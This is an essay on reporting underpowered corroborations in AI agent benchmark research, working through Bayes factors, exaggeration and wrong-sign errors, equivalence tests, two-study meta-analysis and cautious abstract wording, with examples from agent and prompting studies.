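Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they realised that their original measure couldn't distinguish an agent that responds to useless results from one that stops late. They devised a better measure after seeing data, then registered it in their own document as the main outcome for 300 unused questions. This guarded against choosing a measure that happened to suit the old questions. The new questions were of the same type, so they couldn't show that the result holds for other kinds of task. A separate test on 292 claims from a fact-checking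 dataset provides some evidence that it does, but adds only one more kind.

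## How should an underpowered corroboration be reported?

A team can plan a follow-up test carefully and fix its thresholds in advance, yet have the resources only for a test too small to confirm or refute the earlier finding. If the result agrees with that finding, it is an underpowered corroboration. Such agreement should often change a reader's mind very little, but the team may be tempted to write that it "confirms" the finding, as FIRE-Bench did after adding ten tasks.

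Suppose a planning tool raised an agent's success rate by 12 points on 180 software repair tasks, with a standard error of 4 points. The team then tried the tool on 30 booking tasks, each with a different structure, and measured a gain of 5 points with a standard error of 10. The 95 per cent interval runs from 4 to 20 points for the original result and from −15 to 25 for the extension. (These calculations treat the standard errors as exact, which makes the intervals slightly too narrow.)

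### What agreement is worth

The extension will show a gain half the time even if the tool has no effect on booking tasks, and at most every time if the tool does help. Agreement in direction can therefore at most double the odds that the effect is real, and it comes close to that only when the test is large.

How strongly a statistically significant result supports a real effect depends on the test's power. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015), in *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*, divide power by the false-positive rate to get the factor by which a significant result multiplies the odds of a real effect. If the tool's true effect on booking tasks is about 11 points, a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level has 30 per cent power. A significant gain then multiplies the odds of an 11-point effect, against no effect, by 0.30/0.05, or 6. A non-significant result multiplies them by 0.70/0.95,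 or 0.74. The table compares these two possibilities for a reader who initially thinks them equally likely.

| What the reader learns about the extension | Factor | Probability of a real effect afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| It showed a significant gain | 6 | 86% |
| It showed a gain | 1.7 | 63% |
| It showed no significant gain | 0.74 | 42% |
| It showed a gain of exactly 5 points | 0.9 | 48% |

The team could truthfully describe its result in any of the last three ways, but one would make the reader more confident and the other two less. The exact estimate is the best guide because it contains all the information. It slightly favours no effect over an effect of 11 points, since 5 is closer to 0 than to 11. Even the most favourable alternative, a true effect of exactly 5 points, is favoured over no effect by a factor of only 1.13. The extension is somewhat more useful for ruling out very large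 effects, such as a gain of 30 points.

The factor of 6 applies when a reader knows only that the result was significant. A result that barely reaches significance is weaker evidence. For ordinary two-sided tests, Bayarri and colleagues calculate that a p-value of exactly 0.05 favours a real effect by at most about 2.5 to 1, under assumptions they consider reasonable.

### When a small test gives a significant result

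A significant estimate from a small study tends to exaggerate the true effect and may have the wrong sign, as Gelman and Carlin (2014) explain in *Beyond Power Calculations*. With a standard error of 10 points, an estimate must be at least 19.6 points from zero to be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level. If the true effect is 5 points, every significant estimate is far too large or has the wrong sign. Researchers are therefore mistaken when they find such a result especially impressive because the effect showed up despite the odds against it, as they sometimes do.

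They call the second problem a Type S (sign) error. They call the first a Type M (magnitude) error and measure it by the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect. These are the results for a standard error of 10 points:

| True effect (points) | Power | Average size of significant estimates (points) | Exaggeration ratio | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
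|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 24 | 4.8 | 9% |
| 11 | 20% | 25 | 2.3 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 52% | 28 | 1.4 | Under 0.1% |
| 28 | 80% | 32 | 1.1 | Under 0.1% |

In an underpowered study, the average size of a statistically significant estimate hardly depends on the true effect, so a significant gain of 24 points is poor evidence of how much the tool helps. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggerated estimates become a problem when power is below about 50 per cent, and estimates with the wrong sign when it is below about 10 per cent.

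One of their examples is a survey of 2,972 people, in which 56 per cent of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48 per cent for other parents. The difference was significant (p = 0.015), but earlier research on birth ratios suggests that any real difference is well under 1 percentage point. If the real difference were 0.3 points, about 40 per cent of significant results from a survey of this size would point the wrong way, and significant results would overstate the size of the difference 25 times on average.

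These calculations need a plausible true effect from outside the study. For the booking tasks, the team could use several values, including some well below the original 12 points, since that estimate may be too high.

Not everyone finds the calculations useful. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that researchers would do better to test against a minimum effect that matters. It prefers to warn readers about exaggeration with an estimate corrected for selection or with the "critical effect size", the smallest estimate that would have been significant. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S Errors*, says he would not typically use these tools because he does not want to summarise results by their statistical significance. For a small extension, the critical effect size is probably the easiest of these figures to report because it needs no guess about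 the true effect. If readers know that only estimates of about 20 points or more could have been significant, they can see why a significant estimate of 24 may be too high.

### Why a non-significant result is not evidence of absence

The opposite mistake is to conclude that the tool doesn't work on booking tasks because the gain was not significant. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and nearly all of them drew that conclusion from a non-significant result. In the extension, a true gain of 20 points would be non-significant about half the time.

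As Gelman and Carlin point out, a power calculation adds nothing if its effect size comes from the same data. Some researchers still calculate this "observed power", which is 8 per cent for a gain of 5 points with a standard error of 10. In a two-sided test, a p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of about 50 per cent, and a higher p-value gives less. Researchers could therefore blame low power for every non-significant result, even if the study was enormous and the true effect was zero.

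An equivalence test, like the one in *Signed but Not Safe*, can show that an effect is too small to matter. If the team's smallest effect of interest is 10 points, the whole 90 per cent interval has to lie between −10 and 10. The ordinary test of whether the effect differs from zero uses the 95 per cent interval. Together, the two tests allow four possible conclusions.

| Estimate and standard error (points) | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
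|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | −4 to 6 | −5 to 7 | Any effect is too small to matter |
| 5 and 2 | 2 to 8 | 1 to 9 | The effect is real but too small to matter |
| 15 and 4 | 8 to 22 | 7 to 23 | The effect is real and may be large enough to matter |
| 5 and 10 | −11 to 21 | −15 to 25 | Undetermined |

The extension is the last case. It could not have shown equivalence, because a standard error of 10 points makes the 90 per cent interval 33 points wide, too wide to fit into a range of 20 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence when the tool has no effect, the team would need a standard error of 3.4 points, which would take nearly nine times as many booking tasks.

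### The small-telescopes test

Many original studies don't state a smallest effect of interest. For these, *Small telescopes* (Simonsohn, 2015) proposes using the effect size that the original study had a 33 per cent chance of detecting. If a replication shows that the true effect is smaller than that, the original study was too small to have provided good evidence of it.

In an example from Lakens, a study with 21 people in each group found that exposure to organic food made people's moral judgements harsher. The study had a 33 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.38 points on a seven-point scale. A replication with 184 people found a difference of only 0.03 points, which was not significant, but the replication was still informative because it could reject effects as large as 0.38 points.

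In the planning-tool example, the original study had a 33 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 6 points. The one-sided upper limit from the extension is 21 points, so the extension can't rule out an effect of 6. It could have done so only if the measured success rate had been more than 10 points lower with the tool than without it. According to the blog Data Colada, a study needs 2.5 times the original sample to have 80 per cent power to conclude that an effect is undetectably small. By that rule the team would need 450 booking tasks instead of 30, if individual results are equally variable in both fields.

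Lakens points out in *Replication Studies* that the choice of 33 per cent is arbitrary. This threshold also makes a small original study easier to reject than a large one, because a small study could detect only large effects. A threshold based on what matters in practice is better if someone can justify one. In one replication project, the psychologists who ran the original study said in advance that they would consider a difference of 50 milliseconds or less negligible.

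Unlike a replication, an extension to another field doesn't test the original result. Even if a large extension showed that the tool doesn't help with bookings, the original result on software repair could still be right. The team would have to run new software repair tasks to test it.

Showing that the two results are "consistent" doesn't help much either. They differ by 7 points with a standard error of 10.8, which is far from significant, but any extension estimate between −9 and 33 points would have passed this check, including one in which the tool made the agent noticeably worse.

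### What happens when the two results are combined

The standard way to combine two estimates is to weight each by one over its squared standard error:

1. The original result has a weight of 1/4², or 0.0625, and the extension has a weight of 1/10², or 0.01.
2. The combined estimate is (12 × 0.0625 + 5 × 0.01)/0.0725, or 11.0 points.
3. Its standard error is 1/√0.0725, or 3.7 points.

The combined estimate has a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 18 points (p = 0.003). In an abstract this might become "across two domains, the tool improved success by 11 points". But the original result was just as significant on its own and supplies 86 per cent of the weight. The combined estimate would still be significant if the tool had lowered the success rate on booking tasks by 20 points, so it can't be good evidence that the tool helps with bookings, let alone in domains the team never tested.

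Combining results can also carry over bias from the original study. Lakens notes that if researchers publish mainly significant results, the original estimate will tend to be too high, and so will any average that includes it.

The calculation assumes that the tool has the same effect in both domains. A random-effects analysis doesn't make this assumption, but it requires a value for how much the effect varies between domains. The table shows how the result changes with the value assumed.

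| Standard deviation of the effect between domains (points) | Average effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 4 to 18 |
| 3 | 11 | 2 to 20 |
| 10 | 9 | −7 to 26 |

Two domains can't show which row is right. If the true standard deviation were 10 points, two studies of this size would differ significantly only 24 per cent of the time, and the most common estimation method would put the standard deviation at exactly zero 46 per cent of the time. That method also gives zero here. A 95 per cent interval for the standard deviation, calculated from the two results, runs from 0 to more than 100 points, which includes every possible value.

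Medical statisticians know this problem well, because more than a third of the meta-analyses in the Cochrane database of medical reviews combine only two studies, according to *Edgington's Combination Method for Two-Study Meta-Analysis* (2026). *Investigating the heterogeneity of "study twins"* (2023) finds that variation between two studies must be substantial before it becomes apparent. *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* (2016) says that combining two studies whose true effects differ may be considered an unsolved problem.

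Some methods help a little. A Bayesian analysis can borrow a plausible range for the variation from earlier studies, and Edgington's method gives a wider interval when the two results disagree. The German institute IQWiG, which assesses medical treatments, assumes by default that two studies share one effect and describes them separately if they differ substantially. That default is harder to defend for a benchmark extension, because a team chooses a new domain for being different, whereas two medical trials often test the same treatment in similar patients. The team should report the two results separately. If it also gives a combined figure, it should present it as an average over these two sets of tasks.

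### A null result that its own researchers discounted

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali et al., 2026) shows how to report a result that looks much stronger than it is. In its benchmark, an agent has to download trade records page by page from a simulated service, clean them and submit them. The service sometimes returns errors or duplicate rows. The researchers registered a prediction that difficulty that rises as the agent progresses would do more harm than constant difficulty with the same average.

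Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 20 matched pairs of runs each. For each model the difference was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.007 to 0.007. An equivalence test would have ruled out any difference as large as 0.01, but they write, "That is not a powered null, and we do not report it as one."

The interval was narrow because almost nothing in the test could change the score. They had departed from their plan by using software that did much of the agent's work and a score that ignored duplicates and summary rows, the problems they had expected to hurt performance as difficulty rose. A model could affect its score only by choosing to skip a page, and no model did so in any of the 120 runs. More runs would therefore not have made the result more informative.

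The power calculation doesn't solve this either. In a simulation, the design had 99.8 per cent power to detect a difference of 0.209, but the simulation assumed that rising difficulty would directly affect the score. It therefore showed that the statistical test worked, but not that difficulty could affect the score.

The registered plan required the team to treat any departure from it as exploratory. Zhang and colleagues disclose the departure in detail, but they still call this run "the pre-registered result" in their limitations section.

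They then repeated the experiment as planned. Two models showed no significant difference, but GPT-5 did slightly worse under rising difficulty, by 0.011 (p = 0.034). The registered rule required this result from only one advanced reasoning model, so it counted as confirming the prediction. The team reports the confirmation but explains that it means little, because the planned score mostly rewarded the format of the submission and the agent's own account of its work. When they checked the submitted records from the same runs against the correct ones, the difference for GPT-5 disappeared.

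Correcting for the three models tested would also have raised the p-value to about 0.10. All the runs used variants of one task, so even a clear result would have covered only one task structure.

### Failed replications of prompting techniques

Replications that disagree with the original need the same care. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (June 2024) tested five claims about how prompts affect a model's reasoning. They used 750 questions, 150 from each of five benchmarks, and six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Most differences were not statistically significant, and they concluded that most of the techniques don't produce replicable or generalisable improvements.

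Vaugrante and colleagues' data support this conclusion better for some techniques than for others. An earlier study had reported that adding "Let's think step by step" improved accuracy by 36 per cent on average. They found an average improvement of 0 per cent, and with six models and 750 questions they would easily have detected a gain close to the original. They suspect that newer models already reason step by step without being asked, so the earlier result may have been right for older models.

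"Re-Reading" repeats the question in the prompt, and the original study reported that it produced average gains of only 2.5 to 2.9 points. Vaugrante and colleagues found significant improvements for the two Llama 3 models but not for the other four models. Claude 3 Opus gained 2 points (p = 0.26), and the published test statistic implies a standard error of about 1.8 points. A test with that much noise reliably detects only gains of about 5 points or more, so it would probably have missed an effect as small as the original one. The result for Claude 3 Opus is therefore inconclusive, and its estimated gain is close to the original.

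Single comparisons on one benchmark are even less precise. Asking Llama 3-70B to think step by step raised its accuracy by 8.7 points on one benchmark (p = 0.14), but the test could reliably detect only gains of about 16 points or more. A test that paired the two answers to each question could probably have detected smaller gains.

All six models are now out of date, but later evidence also suggests that prompting methods don't help every model. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of running an agent on 15 customer service tasks from tau-bench. One of them, ReAct, asks the agent to write down its reasoning before each action. It gave the lowest score for all three models in the test:

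| Model | Ordinary tool calls | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 40% |

The agreement between the models is less convincing than it looks, because they all attempted the same 15 tasks and none of the three differences was significant. When the researchers repeated one of the 12 combinations of model and method without changing anything, the score rose from 73 to 87 per cent. They therefore present the figures as estimates and don't claim to have tested a hypothesis.

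### What the report should say

For an underpowered corroboration, readers need five pieces of information. The team with the planning tool could give them like this:

- **Number of structures:** 30 kinds of booking task, all from one new domain.
- **Estimate and interval:** a gain of 5 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −15 to 25, separate from the original result.
- **Minimum detectable effect:** 28 points, at 80 per cent power in a two-sided test.
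- **Status:** planned before the team saw any booking results, with no other extensions attempted.
- **Limit on generality:** the evidence supports a claim about software repair tasks like those in the original test.

The number of extensions matters because a team that tries several can report only the one that agrees with the main result. If the tool has no effect outside software repair and the team tries five other domains, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will show a gain.

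The last item follows a 2017 proposal for psychology. In *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, Simons and colleagues ask that the discussion section of every empirical paper include a statement that identifies and justifies the target populations for its findings. For an agent study, the statement could list the kinds of task, the models and the tools that the claim covers, and specify which of these another team would have to keep the same in a replication. Lakens adds that this helps to settle whether a later study is a replication or an extension, which researchers often dispute after the results are known.

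Researchers may worry that a modest claim will attract less attention than a broad one. Simons and colleagues accept that incentives matter, so they want every paper to include such a statement. A team that adopts the practice alone takes a risk, but it also protects itself against a later study that finds no effect in a domain the team never tested.

The abstract needs to state the same limits, since many readers read only the abstract. Suppose the team's draft abstract includes the sentence "Experiments on booking tasks confirm that our planning tool improves agents across domains." The table shows how the team could rewrite this sentence for three possible results, each with a standard error of 10 points.

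| Gain on booking tasks (points) | Sentence for the abstract |
|---|---|
| 5 | "The tool raised success on software repair tasks by 12 points (95% interval 4 to 20); a test on 30 booking tasks was too small to show whether it also helps there (5 points, −15 to 25)." |
| 24 | "The tool raised success on software repair tasks by 12 points (4 to 20) and also helped on 30 booking tasks (24 points, 4 to 44), although a test this small probably overstates the gain." |
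| −8 | "The tool raised success on software repair tasks by 12 points (4 to 20); a test on 30 booking tasks did not show whether it helps or harms there (−8 points, −28 to 12)." |

None of the three sentences includes the phrase "across domains", because even a significant gain on booking tasks would add only one domain. The team can write all three before running the extension, when it doesn't yet know which one it will have to publish.
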